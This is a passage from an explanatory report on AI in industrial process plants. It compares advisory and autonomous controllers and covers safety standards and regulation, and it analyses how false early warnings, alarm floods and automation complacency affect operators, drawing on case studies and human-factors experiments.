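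The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies describe how plants use AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. Plants typically use predictive models in the layers close to the equipment and language models in the business networks above, sometimes on data exported from the plant. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, writing in the magazine POWER, accepts such variation in a draft report but considers it a risk in a process plant. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but the model can still give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

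Text is also harder to check automatically than a command. A local controller can reject a command to open a valve to 140%, but it has no similar test for a sentence telling the operator that the two probes normally disagree. At Cork, that sentence would have been true before the acetone step and dangerously misleading after it.

Honeywell's platform uses a small language model only to turn the plant's written procedures into automated instructions, and process experts verify each one before operators can use it. The model writes nothing new during an emergency, so the experts can check its work without time pressure. They may still approve an instruction that doesn't fit the fault that eventually occurs.

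Suppliers also combine the two kinds of software. Canadian Mining Journal's *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* describes an assistant that lets engineers query a chemical process simulation in ordinary language. The simulation still does the calculations, but the engineer must make sure it is solving the right problem.

### What systems in use may do unasked

The clearest way to compare real systems is by what each may do before anyone approves it.

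| System | What it does unasked | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Evonik's COMPAS | Calculates settings and displays them | In use |
| Google's data-centre cooling | Changes cooling settings (before 2018 it only recommended them) | In use in several centres by 2018 |
| ENEOS Materials' distillation column | Moves two valves | In routine use after a 2022 trial |
| Aramco's Fadhili gas plant | Controls the removal of acid gases | Installed by October 2025, under evaluation |
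| Borouge's Ruwais complex | Corrects some abnormal situations | Proof of concept |

*Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, in Chemical Processing, reports that daily steam use in the butene process fell by an average of 6% after the COMPAS dashboard was introduced in late 2024. The figure comes from a paper by Evonik's own researchers. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the advice from that of other changes. Evonik is also developing a way to send the results to its control systems automatically, which could turn COMPAS from an adviser into an autonomous controller.

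Google made that change because operators using the recommendation system it introduced in 2016 reported that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. If a system recommended new settings every five minutes, operators would receive 288 sets a day. Checking and entering them at two minutes each would take more than nine hours.

Moving from recommendations to direct control didn't obviously save more energy. Gasparik and colleagues report that savings under direct control grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% for the earlier recommendations. The baselines may differ, but Google had accepted smaller savings by confining the autonomous system to a narrower operating range. All these figures come from Google. MIT Technology Review wrote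 that the algorithm managed the cooling "all by itself", whereas in Google's own account operators supervise it.

### The ENEOS column

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has let AI control a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi for more than four years. The column purifies butadiene. Conventional controllers couldn't keep the column's liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa, a Japanese control-system supplier, trained the AI on a simulator using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score.

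Engineers then compared the controller's behaviour with past plant data, including how it handled earlier problems. The checks on live data included whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). Operators reviewed its recommendations for six months and typed in the settings they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

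The AI began moving the valves itself only after that, and did so for 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022. Fixed rules limited its commands. The plant's alarms stayed active, and so did its interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. Operators could stop the AI and return to normal control. The companies report that nobody took over and that all the product met its specification.

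During the trial, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the manager tells this story as a sign of early nervousness that later passed. It also shows that operators who can switch off a system may still feel they need permission. In a fast-moving emergency, the phone call could use up the time they have to act.

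ENEOS formally adopted the controller in 2023. Yokogawa (2023) claims a 40% reduction in the steam used to maintain the liquid level, compared with manual control. It also claims that the same AI model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. In a later customer story, Yokogawa reports that a new, more stable version started up after the shutdown in 2022. Both accounts can be true if the old model would still have worked, but the later one makes this case weaker evidence that a model can remain usable after changes to a plant.

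The evidence for this success comes almost entirely from people with a stake in it. The professor whom Yokogawa quotes works at the institute that developed the algorithm with the company, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The long trial is good evidence about routine operation in hot and cold weather, but much weaker evidence about rare faults. Even if four years have passed without a serious failure, the record is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 16 months, at 95% confidence.

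The manual fallback at Yokkaichi also raises Bainbridge's problem. Experienced operators normally adjusted these valves by hand. An operator who joined after 2022 may never have done this regularly, but has to take over if the AI stops. The plant can keep manual control as a fallback only if its operators keep practicing it.

### Newer trials

Yokogawa (2025) reports a larger application of the same algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated AI agents control a unit that uses an amine solution to remove acid gases from natural gas. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. According to Yokogawa's initial results, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and needed far fewer manual interventions. An Aramco executive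 praised the collaboration in the announcement but gave no figures. The announcement also omits how far the agents may move the process and how often operators have had to stop them.

In Abu Dhabi, Honeywell and the petrochemical company Borouge have tested an AI agent for diagnosing and correcting abnormal situations, which earlier automation left to people. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, by Ford (2026), a Honeywell author, reports that the agent identified and corrected such situations with minimal operator oversight. In January, the trade site Automation.com reported in *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) that Borouge had completed the proof of concept. Honeywell (2026) said in June that the trial showed potential for higher efficiency and reliability, and that more work would follow. Neither Ford nor the June release gives the number of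 situations, how serious they were, or how often the agent was wrong.

Other projects give AI less authority. Honeywell sells an assistant that predicts alarms and leaves the response to operators. The company also plans a platform for Nigeria's Dangote refinery that would help staff find bottlenecks and evaluate adjustments. Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* reports Honeywell's preliminary estimate of more than $60 million a year in benefits. According to TechTarget, industrial AI agents have so far mostly coordinated work, such as deciding which technician to send or which data to check.

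The best-documented autonomous systems also control processes where most mistakes are recoverable. If a data centre's cooling uses too much energy or a column's level drifts, there is usually time to correct it. Their success is therefore limited evidence of how well AI would handle a decision like starting the DECC feed. Staff at ENEOS want to apply the AI to polymerisation next and expect it to be difficult. Polymerisation can run away, as it did at Synthron, so the controller would need to recognise a point of no return as well as keep the process steady.

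### The arguments for autonomy and for advice

Supporters of autonomy argue that it makes plants more consistent. Colin Hams of Honeywell told a users' conference that performance varies by 10% to 25% between shifts because operators differ in experience. Supporters also argue that AI can act faster and track more at once than a person can. Hams said a person can actively monitor three to five items during a start-up or an abnormal event, and a member of the ENEOS team remarked that a person can't operate two valves at the same time, while the AI can. Supporters' other main concern is staffing. Hams expects about 40% of the industrial workforce to retire within the next decade, and Honeywell says its agents can help less experienced operators run a plant with the knowledge of a veteran. The percentages come from Honeywell, a supplier, but ENEOS, a customer, also cites the retirement of experienced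 staff.

Supporters of advisory systems put more weight on accountability. Koch argues that people must be able to trace, audit and verify every decision and keep final authority, because a single misstep in restarting an offshore field can lose a week's production. They also doubt that companies can verify the models well enough. TechTarget cites a 2026 study of industrial AI in which verification and unpredictable outputs were among the barriers to adoption. Evonik adds that historical data cover only a fraction of the conditions a plant can enter, some of which have never occurred.

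If experienced operators are leaving, both advisory and autonomous systems lose a safeguard, because fewer people can recognise bad advice or run the plant by hand. Rare plant states cause a similar difficulty, because they may be as new to the operator as they are to the software. Simulations can supply examples for training both software and people, as Evonik's do for its models, but only of faults that someone has thought to simulate.

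Ford's answer is to extend the AI's authority in steps, with explicit rules about what it may recommend and what it may carry out. ENEOS took a similar approach. Six months of reviewed recommendations are a sensible precaution, but they test only the situations that arise in that time. If a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, there is about a 95% chance that it will not occur during the review.

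Koch sees human authority as compatible with AI that does more than advise. Siemens Energy is supplying control systems for Yggdrasil, a group of three North Sea platforms that the Norwegian oil company Aker BP plans to start up in 2027 and run from a control room on shore. Two of the platforms will normally have nobody on board, and the long-term aim is to start production by pressing one button.

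Mussi and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which railway staff and an AI assistant each propose timetable changes and check the other's proposals. A plant could use software this way to look for missing steps in an operator's plan. At Cork, a program could have checked for acetone flow after the operators decided to start the DECC, and warned them if there was none. It would not have needed to recommend anything, and the operators would already have formed their own view of the batch.

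### What the rules require

The main international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, IEC 61511, calls for the safety system to be separate enough from ordinary control that a failure of one doesn't compromise the other. It also lets a company claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system. An AI controller running on that system falls under the same limit, even if its record is excellent. A company that needs a hundredfold reduction has to get the rest from independent protection.

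CISA's guidance, which agencies from seven countries wrote together, is voluntary. It recommends that plant owners understand the risks of AI, confirm they have a good reason to use it, test and govern it, and build in human oversight and failsafe mechanisms. The risks it lists include models that become less accurate when the process changes, false alarms that distract operators, and staff who lose the skill to run equipment manually. It also warns that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety information when the AI misses it. This risk applies to advisory systems as much as to autonomous ones.

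The EU AI Act is binding, but its high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers only AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A chemical company's batch reactor isn't on that list, and software that only saves energy at a power station may not count as a safety component. The duties for this category were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review) postponed them to 2 December 2027.

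Article 14 of the Act will then require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article mentions particularly for systems that recommend decisions. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how often operators must catch wrong recommendations. A provider could supply a clear display, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button without measuring how often operators notice these errors.

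## Early warnings and how operators respond to them

How closely operators check a message depends partly on how often earlier messages were right. This matters especially for early warnings, which predict a harmful deviation before a measurement reaches its ordinary alarm limit. An earlier warning gives operators more time to act but is more likely to be wrong. Operators who have seen many wrong warnings may ignore a real one.

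### How software predicts an alarm

The simplest way to predict an alarm is to extend a trend. Suppose a reactor is at 55°C, its temperature is rising by 0.5°C a minute, and its alarm sounds at 60°C. Then

time to alarm = (alarm limit − present value) ÷ rate of rise = 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 minutes.

Other predictors replace the straight line with a model of the process, or search past data for patterns that came before earlier alarms.

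A forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches, whatever the method. Suppose sensor noise leaves the rate of temperature rise uncertain by 0.2°C a minute (one standard error). The forecast temperature is then uncertain by 1°C after five minutes and 4°C after 20. If the software forecasts 62°C five minutes ahead, there is about a 98% chance that the reactor will be above 60°C by then, but if it forecasts 62°C 20 minutes ahead, the chance is only 69%. For a 98% chance at 20 minutes, the forecast would have to be 68°C.

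Many trends that point to an alarm in an hour never reach it, because controllers and operators correct most small drifts. Some faults, such as a pump that stops suddenly, give no sign in advance. A designer who wants earlier warnings therefore has to accept more false ones, or demand stronger evidence and miss more real problems. Better sensors or a better model can reduce both kinds of error, but the designer still has to choose a balance between them.

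### Honeywell's assistant

Honeywell released a predictor of this kind in March 2026. Its Experion Operations Assistant runs on the company's plant control system and uses language models to analyse plant data and advise operators of coming problems. Chevron and TotalEnergies were among the first companies to pilot it. Honeywell (2026) reports that in these pilots the assistant predicted problems an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have occurred.

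Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024) describes how the assistant searches past data for similar alarm patterns and the operator actions that resolved them. The operator can choose one of the likely actions and start it with one click. A strip along the bottom of the screen, which Honeywell calls the runway, shows the next few hours. It includes both scheduled activities and predicted events, according to Honeywell's 2025 brochure *Experion Operations Assistant*. That mix may explain why the runway covers hours although the predictions in the pilots came only minutes ahead.

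Honeywell has published how early the predictions came, but not how often they were wrong. Its announcement also omits the number of predictions and the share of alarms that the assistant missed. Trade coverage such as Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) repeats the 5-to-10-minute figure without adding other figures. The average also doesn't show how much the warning times varied. If half the warnings came one minute ahead and half came 14 minutes ahead, the average would be 7.5 minutes, but half the warnings would be nearly useless.

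False warnings are hard to measure once operators act on them. Suppose the software predicts high pressure, the operator opens a valve, and no alarm follows. The operator may have prevented an alarm, or the warning may have been false. The assistant's shift reports include the number of events that operators avoided, and that number could easily include unnecessary actions taken after false warnings. A plant can get a more reliable figure by running the predictor for a few months with its warnings hidden from operators, then comparing the warnings with the alarms that follow.

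Honeywell has an expert approve the assistant's analyses and recommended actions before operators see them, as it does with the automated procedures on its Cognition platform. The expert can judge in advance whether opening a certain valve is the right response to high pressure, but not whether the pressure will rise on a particular night.

### Why most warnings of rare events are false

The positive predictive value of a warning system is the share of its warnings that a real problem follows. It depends on how rare the problem is as well as on how good the software is. If b is the share of periods that contain a real problem, s the share of real problems detected, and f the share of normal periods that set off a warning, then

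positive predictive value = s·b ÷ [s·b + f·(1 − b)].

In a hypothetical plant, software decides every ten minutes whether to warn of an upset. A year has 52,560 ten-minute windows, and 20 of them contain an upset. The software detects 90% of upsets and gives a false warning in 1% of normal windows. Over a year it produces 18 true warnings and about 525 false ones, so about 3% of its warnings are true.

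This software gives 29 false warnings for each true one, a more useful figure for the operator than its accuracy. The supplier could truthfully call it 99% accurate because it is right in 99% of windows, but software that never gave a warning would be right in 99.96% of them.

To reach a predictive value of 70% while still detecting 18 upsets, the plant would have to cut false warnings to about eight a year. The false-positive rate would then be about 0.015%, or one false warning in 6,800 normal windows. The supplier could instead raise the existing software's warning threshold. The table shows how this would reduce the number of upsets detected, under the common assumption that the software's scores for normal and upset windows follow two bell curves of equal width.

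| Software | Upsets detected a year, out of 20 | False warnings a year | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 18 | 525 | 3% |
| Higher threshold | 14 | 53 | 21% |
| Highest threshold | 8.4 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Better software | 18 | 7.7 | 70% |

For most of its warnings to be correct, the existing software has to miss more than half of the plant's upsets.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) write in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that even an alarm system with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can have a very low predictive value if failures are rare. They add that predictive values below 50% are much more common in real workplaces than the higher values researchers had mostly studied.

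Honeywell's pilot trials last 6 to 12 weeks, according to Control Global. In 12 weeks the invented plant would have about 120 false warnings, enough to measure their rate well, but only four or five real upsets, too few to tell whether the software detects 90% of them or 60%. So a supplier that has run such trials should be able to publish a false-warning rate, even if it can't yet publish a reliable detection rate.

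Warnings with a predictive value of 3% can still be useful. If checking one costs $500, as in the earlier cost comparison, the plant spends about $15,000 on checks for each real upset it finds. That is worthwhile if the upset would otherwise cost $2 million, but only if operators keep checking after dozens of false warnings. If five crews share the work, each sees about 109 warnings a year, of which three or four are real. At any moment, the chance that a crew's next 30 warnings will all be false is more than one in three.

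### Acting on warnings and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguished two ways of depending on one. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means taking no action when it gives none. The reasoning, as Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) explain in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, is that false alarms should make people slower to respond to alarms, while missed problems should make them go back to checking the instruments themselves.

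In the invented plant, only 3% of warnings are correct, but 99.996% of silent windows are, because only two upsets a year go undetected among some 52,000 silent windows. An operator who learned from experience would distrust the warnings and trust the silence, even though one upset in ten comes without any warning. Complacency begins this way, because the more reliable the silence is, the less reason operators have to watch the instruments.

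Experimenters disagree about how separate compliance and reliance are. Schuler reviews the evidence in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), a University of Michigan doctoral dissertation. Dixon and Wickens found in 2006 that false alarms and misses had largely independent effects. A year later, Dixon and colleagues compared aids that were 60% reliable and each made only one kind of error. Misses affected only reliance, but false alarms affected both. People who received the false alarms also did worse than people with no aid at a second task, keeping a moving target centred.

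People also seem to forgive false alarms more easily than misses. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler describes, lowering the share of true alarms from 90% to 70% reduced unchecked compliance by roughly a quarter. Lowering the reliability of silence from 98% to only 93% had a similar effect on unchecked reliance. The experimenters suggested that people particularly want to avoid missing a problem. This is mildly encouraging for plants, since it suggests that operators who learn of a miss will go back to their instruments, but the invented plant has only two misses a year for them to learn of.

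A language model may also stay silent about a danger because it was asked about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 written radiology cases, each containing a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding. Four models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked to report everything significant, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. A control-room assistant set to watch column pressure might similarly fail to mention a falling tank level.

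The study is a single-author preprint that used other language models to judge the answers, and none of its cases came from a process plant. The effect was weaker in driving scenarios with more obvious hazards, and newer models may behave differently. In a smaller test of 24 scenarios, a second model given an open-ended instruction to look for omissions recovered every missing finding. A plant could run such a check cheaply, but each extra finding would add a message for the operator.

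### How often people act on a warning

Early experiments showed that people respond to alarms differently depending on what share of them are true. As Manzey and colleagues recount, Getty and others found in 1995 that people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, and much more slowly when only 25% were. The same year, James Bliss and colleagues tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. Only about 10% were more consistent, answering every alarm in the 75% condition or none in the 25% condition.

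Matching is a poor strategy. Someone who answers every alarm when 75% are true makes the right choice 75% of the time. Someone who answers 75% of them at random is right with probability

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

The loss is much greater when upsets are rare. An operator in the hypothetical plant who acted on a random 3% of warnings would respond, on average, to fewer than one of the 18 true warnings a year. The software would still detect 90% of upsets, but the operator would fail to act on nearly all of them.

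Manzey and colleagues varied the share of true alarms more widely, from 10% to 90%, in four experiments with 256 participants. Participants did several jobs at once in a simulated control room, and an alarm system supported one of these jobs. When no more than half of the alarms were true and participants couldn't check them, most participants left a significant number unanswered, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. According to Schuler, many participants ignored nearly all of the alarms when the share of true ones was lowest.

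In the second experiment, participants could look at the underlying data before they responded. Checking took time away from another task, but they ignored far fewer alarms. Making checking more laborious in the third experiment didn't undo the benefit. When the fourth experiment added another task, participants began to ignore alarms again. That result is the most worrying for a plant, because operators are busiest during an upset, when a true warning is most likely.

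Bliss reviewed several of his own studies and found that no more than 12% of people either answered every alarm or ignored every one when they could check the alarms, compared with up to 52% when they couldn't. The chance to check therefore gives people a reasonable alternative to simply obeying or ignoring an alarm.

These experiments are good evidence that false alarms reduce responses, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a plant. Most participants were students, and the penalty for a wrong choice was a lower score or a smaller bonus. They also saw many true alarms in a single session, whereas a crew in the invented plant might wait three months for one. Manzey and colleagues varied the share of true alarms by changing how often real problems occurred, so the chance that no alarm meant no problem also varied, from 98% down to 41%. The share of true alarms was never as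 low as 3% in these studies.

### The 70% estimate

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon asked in 2007 how reliable an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. They combined 35 results from about 20 studies and plotted each aid's effect on performance against its reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at about 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 75%, according to Onnasch and colleagues. Reliability explained 41% of the variation between results, according to Schuler, so most of it came from other factors, such as the task and the kind of error.

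The 70% estimate refers to overall reliability, not to the share of warnings that are true, because Wickens and Dixon pooled results without treating alarms and silences separately. In an experiment where half the trials contain a problem, an aid that is 70% reliable overall may also be right in about 70% of its alarms. The software in the invented plant is well above the 70% threshold in overall reliability, at 99%, but only 3% of its warnings are true.

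In Schuler's synthesis of 22 studies, for each rise of ten percentage points in the share of alarms that were true, the share that people followed without checking rose by about seven points and the share they checked fell by about five. People switched from mostly checking alarms to mostly trusting them when about 70% were true. The equivalent point for silence was about 60%. These points differ from the point where an aid starts to help. Only three articles supplied the data on checking alarms, so the 70% figure is rough.

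On this reading, a warning that is true less than 70% of the time can still be useful if the operator has the time and data to check it. Onnasch and colleagues found something similar for alarms that miss problems. They gave 65 students a flight-simulation task. One group had no alarm, and the others had alarms that detected 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of engine faults. Every group with an alarm, even the least reliable one, did better at the monitoring task than the group without one. But the group with the least reliable alarm had to put more effort into watching the gauges and did relatively worse on another task.

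Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. Unreliable warnings can therefore harm a plant both when operators stop believing them and when operators keep following them. In their experiments, student pilots performed better with an aid that gave four false alarms for each miss than with one that made the two errors equally often. That result may not support setting a low warning threshold in the invented plant, where the software gives more than 260 false warnings for each miss.

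### Warnings that show their own likelihood

Designers can also use a likelihood alarm, which has several grades, such as "possible" and "probable", so that operators can ignore or postpone the weak warnings without learning to distrust the strong ones. In the invented plant, the software could mark warnings that pass the highest threshold in the table as "probable", and about 70% of those would be true. The other 530 or so warnings would include nearly ten real upsets, so operators could not safely ignore the lower grade.

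The experimental results are mixed. Schuler describes a 1988 study by Sorkin and colleagues that compared simple alarms with alarms in four grades. The graded alarms helped only when the participants' other task was difficult. Only six students took part, though each completed thousands of trials. In 2017, Fletcher and colleagues tested a likelihood display in a simulated search for submarines. The display didn't make people better at telling real targets from false ones, but it changed where they looked and how readily they reported a target.

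*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports a more discouraging result. On every trial, participants received a judgement from a fairly accurate aid, along with an estimate of how certain that judgement was. Ideally, they would have weighted the aid's judgement and their own by how reliable each was. Instead, they performed close to the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled, and combined information much less well than pairs of people do. They used the aid far too little, even though they could see the certainty estimates.

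How a display shows the likelihood may matter as much as whether it shows it at all. Schuler cites an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to work out the chance that a patient with a positive test had the disease. The doctors got it right in 10% of cases when they were given probabilities, and in 46% when they were given counts of patients. A warning might therefore include a count, such as "one of the last 30 warnings like this was real". That would be easier to understand than a false-positive rate, and it would stop operators from assuming that a particular warning must be right because the software is 99% accurate.

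Telling people how reliable an alarm is can also help them learn faster. Schuler found that participants who received likelihood information adjusted their behaviour slightly sooner than those who had to learn it from experience. The advantage could be larger in a plant, where people gain that experience slowly. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey describe graded alarms and access to the underlying data as remedies for the cry-wolf effect and study them together. Access to the data looks more valuable for a batch reactor, because a grade comes from the same software as the warning and shares its mistakes.

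### Faster diagnosis without better diagnosis

Even a true warning helps only if the operator works out what is causing the problem. Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*. In their study, 61 chemical engineering students watched a simulated depropanizer, a distillation column that separates propane and similar gases from heavier ones. A fault developed in each run, and the student chose its cause from a list. Every student did some runs with ordinary alarms and others with an added panel that predicted which alarms were about to sound.

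The predictions came an average of 28 seconds before the alarms. Students who used the extra time opened the relevant trend chart about 14 seconds before the alarm sounded. On average they reached a diagnosis in 124 seconds with the predictions and 144 seconds without them. Their diagnoses were no more accurate. The average score was 0.65 with predictions and 0.70 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

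Results differed between strong and weak students, which the average does not show. The highest-scoring third were faster with predictions and kept an accuracy of 0.94. The lowest-scoring third were also faster, but their accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.29. They opened fewer charts with predictions, although a larger share of those charts were relevant. They may have settled on the first explanation that fitted the predicted alarm. The researchers sorted the students by score after the experiment, and each group had only about 20 people, so the fall in accuracy needs confirmation.

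More than three-quarters of the students considered the predictions helpful. Operators' opinions are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how often they find the right cause. The finding also bears on the claim that predictive software can make up for inexperience. Control Global quotes Honeywell's Cesar Bravo as saying that the assistant will "make every operator the best operator", and the article suggests that its step-by-step help will particularly benefit newer operators. In Adhitya and colleagues' experiment, the predictions came without such help, and the people who most needed support became faster but possibly less accurate.

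The experiment favored predictions more than a plant would, because every run contained a real fault. But the short notice put them at a disadvantage. Students had 28 seconds, while operators in Honeywell's pilots had several minutes, which might be enough to examine the evidence properly. Earlier warnings, however, are based on fewer symptoms. At Cork, a prediction made before the DECC feed began would have had to rely on the missing acetone flow and the disagreement between the probes, because the reaction had not yet produced any heat.

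### Alarm floods

The equipment in a plant is connected, so one fault can set off many alarms. In the depropanizer simulation, a weakening pump reduced the flow of cool liquid back to the top of the column. The temperature at the top rose, followed by the level in a drum, the temperatures lower down and finally the pressure. The pump eventually triggered alarms on all eight of the variables that had them. An operator who sees these alarms has to work out which one points to the cause.

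An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Human Reliability's *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response* distinguishes it from a build-up of standing alarms, which remain active after operators have acknowledged them. A flood leaves operators no time to think, while standing alarms clutter the screen and can hide an important new alarm.

The explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is the standard example. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated and found that liquid was collecting in a vessel because an outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Adhitya and colleagues report that the two operators on duty received 275 alarms in the 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. The explosion slightly injured 26 people, and repairs cost £48 million, not counting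 lost production. The HSE named poorly designed displays and poorly prioritised alarms among the main causes.

The operators at Milford Haven needed to see that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, but hundreds of alarms about the consequences made that harder. Predictive software would have helped only if it had directed them to the valve. If it had predicted each alarm separately, it would have added as many as 275 messages, and if it had relied on the valve's position signal, it could have produced a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

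After accidents like this, the industry developed standards for alarm systems. Honeywell's *Alarm Management Standards* identifies the main ones as EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard on which the international standard IEC 62682 builds. They use similar performance measures. A common benchmark is that an operator can handle about one alarm every ten minutes over the long run, or roughly 150 a day, and that more than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. At Milford Haven, each operator's share of the alarms was nearly 13 times that flood level.

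Counting alarms doesn't show whether they are worth answering. The invented plant's software produces about 1.5 warnings a day, around 1% of what the yardstick allows, so it would pass an audit of alarm rates even though 97% of its warnings are false. If a company ran separate predictors for 100 different kinds of upset, each performing like the first, they would produce about 150 warnings a day and leave no room in the operator's allowance for ordinary alarms. A plant that adds predictions therefore needs a limit on false warnings as well as on the total.

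### The credit for an operator's response

Engineers have to decide how much protection they can expect from an operator who receives an alarm. They often use layer-of-protection analysis, which starts with how frequently a dangerous fault occurs and multiplies it by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. Suppose cooling fails once in ten years, the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in 100. Then

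accident rate = 0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or one accident in 10,000 years.

Analysts usually credit an operator's alarm response with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk. They give that credit only if the alarm works independently of whatever caused the fault, the operator has a clear action to take, and there is enough time to take it. Engineers can design a safety instrumented system to reduce risk a hundredfold or a thousandfold. The figure for operators is low because long experience shows that people under pressure miss alarms, misread them or respond too late.

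A predictive warning would struggle to earn even that credit by itself. The software in the invented plant misses 10% of upsets, which uses up the entire allowance for failure before the operator has done anything. If the operator then responds correctly to 80% of true warnings, the combined layer succeeds in

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

of upsets. It fails in 28%, so it reduces risk by a factor of about 3.6. If the operator has slipped into answering 3% of warnings, it reduces risk by less than 3%. The ordinary alarm still sounds if the operator ignores the prediction, but the plant can't count both as full layers. They often share a sensor, and they always share the operator, who may already have decided that the problem is imaginary.

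The pipeline rupture near Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010 shows how long operators can continue to discount a warning. The pipeline, which belonged to the Canadian company Enbridge, broke during the last stages of a planned shutdown. Leak-detection software, which compared the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it, raised alarms. Control room staff attributed the alarms to column separation, a gap that forms in the oil when pressure drops. Column separation is normal during a shutdown and can produce the same alarms as a leak.

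The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, found that the company took more than 17 hours to discover the rupture. In that time, staff started the line twice to try to fill the supposed gap. These two attempts pumped out 81% of the more than 840,000 gallons of crude oil that escaped. A company rule allowed staff to run the line under such alarms for no more than ten minutes, but they ran it for longer because they thought they knew the cause. The control room learned of the leak from a worker at a local gas company who had seen the oil.

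The staff at Marshall received far fewer alarms than the operators at Milford Haven and had hours to consider them. But they wrongly attributed the alarms to a gap in the oil inside an intact line, a harmless cause that had often been the correct explanation before. Each restart should have tested this explanation, because pumping more oil into an intact line would have closed the gap and ended the alarms. When the alarms continued, the staff concluded that the gap was larger than they had thought. An operator whose last 30 early warnings were false has a similar reason to dismiss the next one.

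## How automation complacency arises

At Marshall, the control room staff explained away a correct warning. When the automation gives no warning, operators may not check the instruments at all. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual failures warrant. Several experiments have found that people miss more events when a machine helps them monitor. Researchers still disagree about whether to call this complacency, because that depends on how much checking the failures warranted.

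### From a good record to a missed failure

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and concludes that attention plays the central role. In this account, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

Suppose software at the Cork plant had checked the vessel before every DECC addition for a year and had always been right. The operators would come to expect it to be right. They also have drums to move and records to fill in, and people notice when those jobs aren't done, so the operators would spend less time on the probe readings. At first they would skip the readings only on busy nights, but later they would skip them on quiet ones too. If the software then passed a vessel with no acetone in it, nobody would be checking the probes.

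Operators who skip checks also miss the errors that would prompt them to check more. An operator who checks a tenth of the recommendations has a chance to see only a tenth of the errors, and the rest go unnoticed unless they do visible harm. The software therefore seems more reliable as operators check less.

Simple learning may be enough to produce this pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a learning neural network that reproduces the decline in monitoring, along with the effects of varying the automation's reliability and of occasionally handing control back to the operator. These findings were already known, so the match doesn't prove that people learn in the same way, but it suggests that a diligent person could become complacent without ever deciding to take less care.

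### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

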